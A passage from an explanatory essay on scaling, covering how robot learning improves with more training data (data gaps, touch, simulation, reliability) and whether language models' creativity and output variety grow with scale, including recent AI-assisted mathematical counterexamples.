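Zheng and colleagues define *D* as hours, but the error would then be negative at 20,000 hours, so *D* must mean thousands of hours. The error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. If the line continued, it would reach zero at about 3 million hours, which is impossible for data with any randomness. A power law through the same two end points stays within 3 percent of the line over the measured range, so the two are hard to tell apart from the measurements, but the power law predicts an error of about 0.007 at 3 million hours. Zheng and colleagues sensibly decline to extrapolate.

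Other groups found similar trends in 2026:

- *Motus2* (2026) repeats the result with stereo video, from 2,000 to 20,000 hours.
- In *HumanScale* (2026), error on robot tasks was still falling after 5,000 hours of first-person video, and its title states that such video can outperform real robot data for pretraining.
- *UniWAM* (2026) reports that adding human video to robot data began to help only at around 1,000 hours.
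- In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success on 25 tasks rose as robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with much the same trend on three types of robot.

The curve may not be an ordinary power law. *RoboJEPA* (2026) studies world models, which predict what will happen after a robot acts. The researchers fitted curves to models with up to 2 billion parameters, then used those curves to predict the error of models with 4 and 8 billion. The standard power law's predictions were off by two to three times as much as those of a formula whose exponent changes with compute.

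These results concern prediction error, but people want robots to finish tasks. Lin and colleagues found that the error often didn't match how well a robot worked in the real world, so they counted attempts instead. Zheng and colleagues found that the two were closely correlated, but their models differed only in the amount of pretraining data. Among language models too, loss predicts task performance fairly well within one series but poorly across developers. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, also raises the question of how much of NVIDIA's gain depends on a robot hand that closely resembles a human one. Pretraining on data from people also helped a robot with three fingers per hand, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on a close resemblance.

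Generalist's later models have the most striking results, all reported by the company itself. In April 2026, it reported that GEN-1 succeeded 99 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for GEN-0 and 19 percent for a model without pretraining. GEN-1 was pretrained on more than 500,000 hours of data from devices worn by people. The averages match the results for three tasks: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. Each task took about an hour of robot data. The company had also changed its algorithms and added reinforcement learning, so the rise from 64 to 99 percent doesn't measure the effect of more data alone.

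Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* followed in August. After seeing a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training, the model succeeded 59 percent of the time across ten short, simple tasks. As with GPT-3, nobody had designed it to learn this way. Ten small training steps on five minutes of data raised the success rate to 83 percent. The model's error was still falling after eight months of pretraining, though the company had also changed the model during that time.

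### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known argument that robots lack the data to improve as language models did comes from Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings he knew of held about one year of data. At that rate, he writes, it would take 100,000 years to get a robot model trained on as much data as ChatGPT.

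The first figure is easy to check for text. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes a reading speed of 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens per word. A person who never stopped to sleep would then get through

300 × 1.3 × 60 × 8,766 ≈ 205 million tokens a year

so 100,000 years corresponds to about 20 trillion tokens. That lies between the training sets of Llama 3 and Qwen3, so the estimate is reasonable.

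The second figure is out of date. These are some of the larger collections, with DROID, a research dataset that Clark (2024), in *Import AI 366*, called giant when it came out:

| Collection | Hours | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | An industrial robot in 564 scenes |
| Physical Intelligence, π0 | about 10,000 | Robots |
| NVIDIA, EgoScale | 20,854 | People, on first-person video |
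| Xiaomi | over 100,000 | People with hand-held grippers |
| Generalist, GEN-1 | over 500,000 | People wearing devices |

Half a million hours is 57 years, so by Goldberg's measure the gap had shrunk from 100,000-fold to about 1,750-fold within eight months. In late 2025 Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week, or 59 years of recordings every year. These recordings don't contain robot commands, which Goldberg considers essential, but if GEN-1 can learn a task from an hour of robot data, most of the training data doesn't need them.

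Hours are also a strange unit for comparing text with video. It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* assumes that a robot sees ten images a second, each worth one token because successive images are nearly identical. On that assumption, GEN-1's data come to 18 billion tokens, about a thousandth of 20 trillion. The essay also notes that models represent an image with hundreds of tokens. At 300 tokens per image, the data come to 5.4 trillion, and 20 trillion is less than four times as many. Nobody knows which conversion is closer to what a robot learns from an image.

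Sergey Levine, of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives an intermediate estimate. Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* quotes him as saying that his company's data were "between one and two orders of magnitude" short of the datasets used to train image and text models. If he meant the roughly 10,000 hours used to train π0, the target would be 100,000 to 1 million hours, and the largest collections have already reached that range.

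It Can Think estimates how long a company would need to collect 2 trillion useful tokens, the amount Llama 2 trained on. At ten tokens a second, one robot running nonstop would take about 6,300 years. The essay raises this to 70,000 to allow for idle time and useless data, then divides by 1,000 robots, by 10 for simulated data and by 10 for human video. The result is 0.7 years, at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars. Every factor is a guess, and the two factors of 10 multiply only if simulation and video teach different things. If both leave out the same difficult part, such as the contact between fingers and an object, the 1,000 robots would still have to learn it from data they collect themselves, which is slower.

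People learn physical skills from far less than 100,000 years of data. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *the sample efficiency black hole*, a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. So a robot doesn't inherently need that much data, and a better learning method could make the comparison irrelevant.

### Brooks on touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are collecting the wrong data, however much they collect. Learning from raw examples succeeded in speech recognition, image labelling and language, and in each, he says, engineers could start from a format that people had already developed to send sounds, pictures or words to one another. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs, so anyone training a model on recordings made this way knew they contained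 the necessary information. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

Video shows how hands move but not the sensations of touch that guide them. The smooth skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. In an experiment that Brooks describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, who in March 2025 called it "a few-years-away problem". Both men have a commercial interest, since NVIDIA sells chips for robots and Brooks's company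 makes wheeled robots for warehouses.

The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one Brooks draws. The woman did light the match, so touch made her faster and more reliable but wasn't indispensable. However, she also had a lifetime of practice with feeling in her fingers. When a teleoperator folds a shirt using a robot's cameras, without feeling the cloth, that shows the task is possible without touch. The tasks operators can't do this way are a better guide to where touch matters. Brooks quotes a colleague's estimate that teleoperated robots are precise to about 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough for folding towels but far too coarse for threading a needle.

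The results since September 2025 count against his strongest claim, that visual data can't possibly be enough to learn dexterity. NVIDIA's robot sorts cards and operates a syringe, and its listed equipment includes three cameras but no touch sensors. The same experiments support part of his argument, because finger movements mattered. When Zheng and colleagues pretrained on wrist movements alone, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. In the charger experiment, the robot with the largest model took a median of 114 seconds when it succeeded, which is very slow for plugging something in. His forecast about profitable humanoids is still unresolved.

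Some researchers are already trying to record touch. A group at MIT attaches a robot hand to a glove, so that it moves with the wearer's hand while sensors on its fingers record each contact. This should produce better data than video, but it brings back the expense of needing a robot for every hour of recording.

### Simulation, shared data and working robots

Simulation avoids that expense because a computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once and let them learn by trial and error. By 2019, Waymo had driven a thousand times as many miles in simulation as on the road. Figure AI taught its humanoid to walk by trial and error in simulation. Walking suits this method because engineers can describe the physics of legs and ground fairly accurately.

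Handling objects is much harder to simulate. The outcome depends on microscopic friction and on how soft things bend, and Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can determine whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. One remedy is to randomly vary friction, weight and other properties in the simulation, in the hope that the real world falls within the range. OpenAI successfully used this method to teach a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, which took the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated experience. That is more than a tenth of Goldberg's 100,000 years for a single skill, so a year of simulated experience is clearly less useful than a year of real experience.

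Video already on the web is plentiful but hard to use. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he argues that software can't recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture. First-person recording partly avoids this problem. NVIDIA's software estimated hand positions imprecisely in most of its video, yet the robots still improved with every increase in data. In the later stage of training, the team linked human movements to the robot's using gloves and wrist trackers, and needed only 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data.

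Laboratories can also share data between different robots. For Open X-Embodiment, 21 institutions pooled about a million recordings from 22 types of robot. Two robots with different joints need different motor commands to lift the same cup, so pooling works best when the recordings describe what the hand does. Xiaomi expresses each movement relative to the hand's current position, so "forward five centimetres" is recorded as the same numbers for every arm. A separate controller then calculates which joints to turn. Movements through space can therefore transfer between robots, but fingers, grip strength and reach still differ.

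Goldberg prefers to put robots to work and learn from what they do. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has collected 200,000 hours of data from machines that have sorted 100 million packages, according to MIT LIDS. That is about 22 years of data, far more than the one year in his headline comparison, but it covers a narrow kind of work. To make robots reliable enough to employ, he would combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as explicit planning of the arm's path. The chief weakness of this approach is repetition. Packages at least differ from one another, but a welding robot does the same thing all day, and Lin and colleagues' evidence suggests that its thousandth hour would add almost nothing.

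### Why rare failures matter more

A language model can be useful despite many mistakes, because a reader can throw away a bad draft and ask for another. A robot that drops a glass leaves broken glass to clean up, and every stoppage in a factory takes up a person's time.

GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, or about 300 an hour. At a 99 percent success rate, it fails about three times an hour, so a person looking after 20 such robots would have to step in about once a minute. To fail only once in an eight-hour shift, a robot would need a success rate of about 99.96 percent, or 24 times fewer failures. If failures fell as slowly with the number of settings as the shortfall did in Lin and colleagues' experiments, that would take 40 to 1,200 times as many settings. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks need a success rate above 99 percent.

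Average prediction error is a poor guide to such failures. In most of a recording, the hand is moving through empty air, where a small mistake is harmless. Suppose a plug touches the socket in 2 percent of the frames, and the model's error is the same in every frame. If a better model halves the error in the contact frames alone, the average falls by just 1 percent, even though the improvement could decide whether the plug goes in. Demonstrations make the problem worse because they mostly show people succeeding, so a robot that drifts off course may end up in a position that no operator was ever in.

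Testing reliability is also slow. Generalist shows a robot packing phones 100 times in a row without failing, but a robot with a true failure rate of 3 percent could still do that. Showing with the same confidence that a robot fails less than once in 2,400 attempts would take about 7,200 attempts without a failure, or 24 hours of box folding. A language model can answer that many test questions in minutes.

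The best argument for Goldberg's approach is that working robots encounter rare failures in normal use. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and Waymo's cars sometimes meet a situation they don't recognise. In both cases a person helps, and each intervention can become a training example of the kind that demonstrations lack. A company can collect these examples only if customers accept robots that still need help.

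## Whether creative ability grows with scale

Robots lacked recorded data, but stories, poems and scientific papers are plentiful, so language models should gain a lot from scale in creative work. However, the gain is hard to measure. *Creative Priming* (2026) uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's definition of creativity as the ability to produce ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. An idea may be new only to whoever has it, or new to everyone. This difference is shrinking for models, because a model trained on most of what people have written has most old ideas in its training data.

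Boden also distinguished three kinds of creativity:

- Combining joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in a detective story told through tax forms.
- Exploring searches within known rules for something nobody has found yet, such as a new chess opening.
- Transforming changes the rules, so that ideas that used to make no sense become possible. Geometers did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

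A model could become very good at combining without ever transforming anything. It could also write an excellent poem but give almost the same one to everyone who asks. Variety across answers should therefore be measured separately from the novelty and value of each answer.

### The case that scale only improves imitation

Sceptics argue that pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people have already written, so the model learns what is typical. On this view, a larger model learns this more accurately, so scale should improve its imitation but not make its writing more original.

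A model minimises its loss by giving every continuation the right probability, including the rare ones. If one writer in a thousand compares time to a glacier, a perfect predictor would do so once in a thousand attempts. It would be about as original as the people who wrote its training data, but no more so. Its text would be more typical than theirs if the sampling software favoured the most likely tokens.

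*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares the diversity of base models' output with that of their training data. Continuations by the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 were 33 percent less diverse than the training data when the software always chose the most likely token. The gap shrank to 12 percent when the software sampled from the model's full probability distribution. The method of choosing tokens therefore explains most of the gap, but the model also misses some of the variety in its data. Larger models in the older Pythia family also had a substantial gap.

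Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested how variety changes with size. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion, each in a base and a post-trained version, and had them write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story's genre, location, main character's name and five other features. The measure of variety was the entropy of the labels:

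H = −Σ p ln p

Here *p* is the share of stories with a given label, and e^H is the effective number of labels. Ten equally common locations count as 10, but if one of the ten appears in 91 percent of the stories and the other nine in 1 percent each, they count as only 1.6.

Larger base models wrote more varied stories, the opposite of what the sceptical argument predicts, but larger post-trained versions generally wrote less varied ones. Springer and colleagues attribute this to the examples used in post-training, which are much narrower than the web. A larger model fits these examples more closely, and adding more of them reduced variety further.

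Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through each stage of post-training. They measured how much the answers to a prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| Version | Imitating example answers | Learning from preferred answers | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
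|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

The Think version was trained to imitate the written reasoning of only two other models, and it lost most of its variety at that stage. RL-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, lost very little. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, and losing those is not a drawback.

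Developers can also avoid much of this loss of variety. Springer and colleagues pretrained a model to write a short note on topic and content before each text, and kept post-training from changing how it chose those notes. At 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85 percent of the gap in variety between the post-trained model and the base model. Many large chatbots are less varied than small ones, as the sceptics say, but mostly because of how developers choose to train them.

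The effect of size is also less regular than the story experiment suggests. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had Llama 3.1 models play a hiding game against an opponent who knew their probabilities, so only unpredictable players did well. The base model won 67 percent of rounds at 8 billion parameters and 76 percent at 70 billion. The win rate of Meta's post-trained version fell from 44 to 31 percent, but three versions with other post-training improved with size. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the larger model was less random than the smaller one in every version, including the base model.

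### Tests of divergent thinking

Most tests of creativity measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In the Alternative Uses Task, test-takers list unusual uses for a common object, such as a fork. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible, and their score is based on the average distance in meaning between the nouns.

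Early results seemed to show creative ability improving with scale. The review *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-3 was less original than people on the alternative uses task, and that GPT-4 did at least as well as people on a set of tests. In *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, Chen and Ding (2023) found that GPT-4 outscored 96 percent of people on the word task, while GPT-3.5 scored above average.

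Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, then tested 14 models and found no improvement over the previous 18 to 24 months. On the word task, GPT-4o averaged the 43rd percentile of human scores, whereas an earlier study had put GPT-4 at the 83rd. These are the average percentiles for six of the models:

| Model | Ten unrelated words | Alternative uses |
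|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 75 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 78 |
| o3-mini | 36 | 77 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 82 | 71 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47 | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, 7 billion parameters | 23 | 72 |

The models rank in nearly opposite orders on the two tests. GPT-4.5, which took about ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4, scored higher than GPT-4o on the word test but lower on the uses test. Plotting creativity against scale would therefore give a different curve for each test.

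Haase and colleagues also report that only 3 of 1,061 responses on alternative uses, or 0.28 percent, reached the top tenth of human scores. These scores are probably for whole lists, because each prompt asked for 100 uses and 1,061 is far too few to be a count of single ideas. A list with two brilliant uses among dozens of dull ones would get a middling score, so the low percentage may hide some brilliant ideas.

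*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out a more basic flaw in the word task. The task rewards novelty alone, so randomly chosen words can score well. When the researchers counted novelty only in answers that were also appropriate to the task, smaller models tended to be more novel and larger ones more appropriate.

Newer models don't fit well with the idea of a peak. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average originality of the models compared, and longer answers did not explain most of the leading models' advantage. Reasoning may matter more than size. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (2025) reports that originality and usefulness don't rise steadily with parameter count, but that reasoning models clearly outperform ordinary models of the same size.

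### Correctness and novelty as models grow

Value can be defined more strictly when the answer is a program, because a computer can run it. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores each program as quality multiplied by novelty, so a program that fails its tests scores zero however novel it is. Some problems require combining code from different areas. Others test exploration by banning, one after another, the methods that previously solved a known problem.

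Across six post-trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models solved more problems, while the novelty of their programs fell or levelled off. The overall score rose mostly because more of the programs worked, and it rose more for combination than for exploration. Reasoning helped with exploration but hardly with combination.

Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the common patterns in their training data more firmly. But Springer and colleagues found that variety fell with size in the post-trained Qwen2.5 models and rose with size in the base models, so post-training could equally explain the result. A stronger model is also not necessarily less novel. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 36 percent of the combination problems, compared with 9 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and Gemini's programs had slightly higher novelty scores (1.64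 compared with 1.56).

In chemistry, a larger model's loss of variety can outweigh its gain in correctness. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) tested models on generating molecules with specified properties. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters met the requirements more often than the 8-billion-parameter version but kept returning to similar molecules. On a score that requires both success and variety, the small model got 0.556 and the large one 0.205. The small model might therefore suit a chemist who wants a hundred different candidates to test, though the large one is the better choice for finding a single molecule that works.

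### Fiction and shared ideas

Readers can prefer each story that a post-trained model writes and still find the collection monotonous. Karouzos and colleagues measured the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories per prompt in the base model's output and about 2.6 after post-training. Yet GPT-4.1 mini, as judge, preferred the post-trained stories more than 97 percent of the time. A model judge may share other models' tastes, but West and Potts found a similar trade-off with human judges in a small poetry contest, where base models wrote the most original poems and post-training favoured pleasantness.

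People who take ideas from a model can also produce less varied work. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), AI ideas made individual stories better, but the stories were more alike than those written without help. Each writer gains from the suggestions, so none has a reason to stop using them, even if readers end up with less variety.

Expert readers' dislike of AI prose also depends on how the model was trained. Chakrabarty and colleagues, in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), had professionally trained writers and three leading chatbots imitate the styles of 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. When the chatbots worked only from a prompt, readers with graduate training in writing preferred the human passages. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's books, both they and general readers preferred the AI's passages.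 AI-text detectors flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. This is strong evidence that models aren't limited to the familiar chatbot style, but weaker evidence that they can be original, since the task was to imitate other writers.

Models from different developers can also resemble one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They scored the similarity of answers by comparing numerical summaries of their meaning, with identical answers scoring 1. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

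Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request inevitably score as similar on this measure. They found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers, and people asked for a metaphor about time might also choose a river.

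In a new sample of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so users can recover some of it, but running several companies' models side by side may add fewer ideas than one would expect.

### Research ideas before and after testing

Blind reviewers in an earlier study had rated AI research ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. To find out whether the ideas led to good research, Si and colleagues, in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some by people and some by a language model. Other experts then reviewed the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the changes in score:

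| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The effectiveness score of the AI ideas fell from 6.00 to 4.13 after the work was done, while that of the human ideas barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. Before the work, reviewers had to guess whether a method would succeed, and they evidently guessed too high for the AI proposals. The study shows that a chart of how novel or promising ideas sound would be a poor basis for forecasting scientific progress. It doesn't show that the AI ideas were worse, because the final difference in effectiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

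### Two mathematical discoveries

A proof doesn't depend on reviewers' guesses in this way. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. According to Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*, researchers gave the model the problem and left it to work.

Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid can give many such pairs because some distances occur in it many times. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a circle of radius √65 around one grid point passes through 16 others. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 turns these into unit distances. Erdős obtained a count that grows slightly faster than *n* by using larger numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways. He conjectured that no arrangement could give a much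 higher count, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the count would stay below n^(1+ε) once *n* was large enough.

The model found arrangements that break this limit. One can treat grid points as numbers of the form a + bi, where *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from more complicated systems, which grew more complicated still as the number of points increased. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues simplify the proof and get an ε of about 6 × 10^−38. MAA's *AI solves an 80-year-old Erdős problem* reports that Will Sawin, one of the group, has since raised it to 0.014. Sawin explains that people could have missed the construction because swapping the grid for any single richer system gives a bound no better than Erdős's, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of them.

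The mathematicians disagree about how original this was. Much of the number theory was already in the literature. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a suitable team of experts would have found the counterexample if they had looked, but that they had no particular reason to. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample and made no progress. Arul Shankar thinks the proof shows that models can have original, ingenious ideas and carry them out.

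Timothy Gowers suggests judging a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. His rough measure of difficulty is 2^k + t, where *k* is the length of the hints in bits and *t* is the time the expert then takes. "Look for a counterexample" might be a one-bit hint, though a valuable one when everyone believes the conjecture. He guesses that this proof needs fewer hints than Guth and Katz's solution to a related Erdős problem. He would still have recommended this proof to a leading journal without hesitation. He also bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easy in hindsight.

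The second discovery came in July, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on social media (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the answer, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026).

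The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that every such map can be reversed. Fable's map turns three numbers into three numbers and has a determinant of −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it cannot be reversed.

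In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao says the counterexample can be verified extremely quickly, but thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. The counterexample is a map given by three polynomials of degree seven, which have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Its Jacobian determinant could have had about 1,300 nonconstant terms, and all of them must vanish.

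Mathematicians have since found a more natural route to it. A cubic polynomial with three different factors can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways, so multiplication can send three different pairs to the same result. Tao restricts this multiplication to a chosen set of pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He has no completely satisfying geometric explanation for this equivalence.

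These results refute the claim that models can only reproduce what is typical, since the typical view was that Erdős was right. Whether they also refute the claim that models only recombine existing ideas depends on what counts as recombination. The unit distance proof combines number theory with geometry and explores a generalisation of Erdős's own grid. If that counts as recombination, then so does much celebrated human mathematics, and recombination is enough to solve a famous problem that specialists had failed to solve for 80 years. Neither result clearly transforms a field. Thomas Bloom notes that the unit distance proof introduces no powerful new geometric tools, though he expects it to lead number theorists to work on other problems in geometry.

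### Why taste is harder to extrapolate

A reliable check lets a developer benefit from rare successes. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a success rate *p* of one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 5,000 give more than 99 percent. The failures use compute but do no other harm, because the check discards them. Reinforcement learning can then reward the successes and raise *p*. More compute can therefore lead to more discoveries even if the average attempt remains poor.

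The attempts must differ, however, and post-training makes this harder by reducing variety. On school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that 16 answers from a post-trained model amounted to only about 1.3 different ones. The attempts must also be easy to check. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports Tao's view that verification becomes the bottleneck once ideas take almost no effort to produce. A computer can check the Jacobian map in moments, but Si and colleagues needed 43 researchers to test their ideas.

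Forecasters can't yet plot originality against scale, even in mathematics. OpenAI has linked its first results on open problems to a particular level of pretraining loss, but forecasters can't tell from a few famous successes how many attempts failed or how much compute each one took.

Fiction has no check that could pick the best of 1,000 drafts. A developer can train a second model to predict human ratings, but people disagree about what is good. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each item they tested, and found that models acting as judges matched human ratings less closely where the raters disagreed. In the experiment on literary styles, general readers favoured AI prose by a wider margin than trained writers did, so a forecast of literary quality depends on whose preferences it uses. Standards for fiction also change over time. Unlike a proof, which stays correct, a metaphor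 becomes less surprising as more writers use it, so a model that learned to please readers in 2026 might bore readers in 2030.
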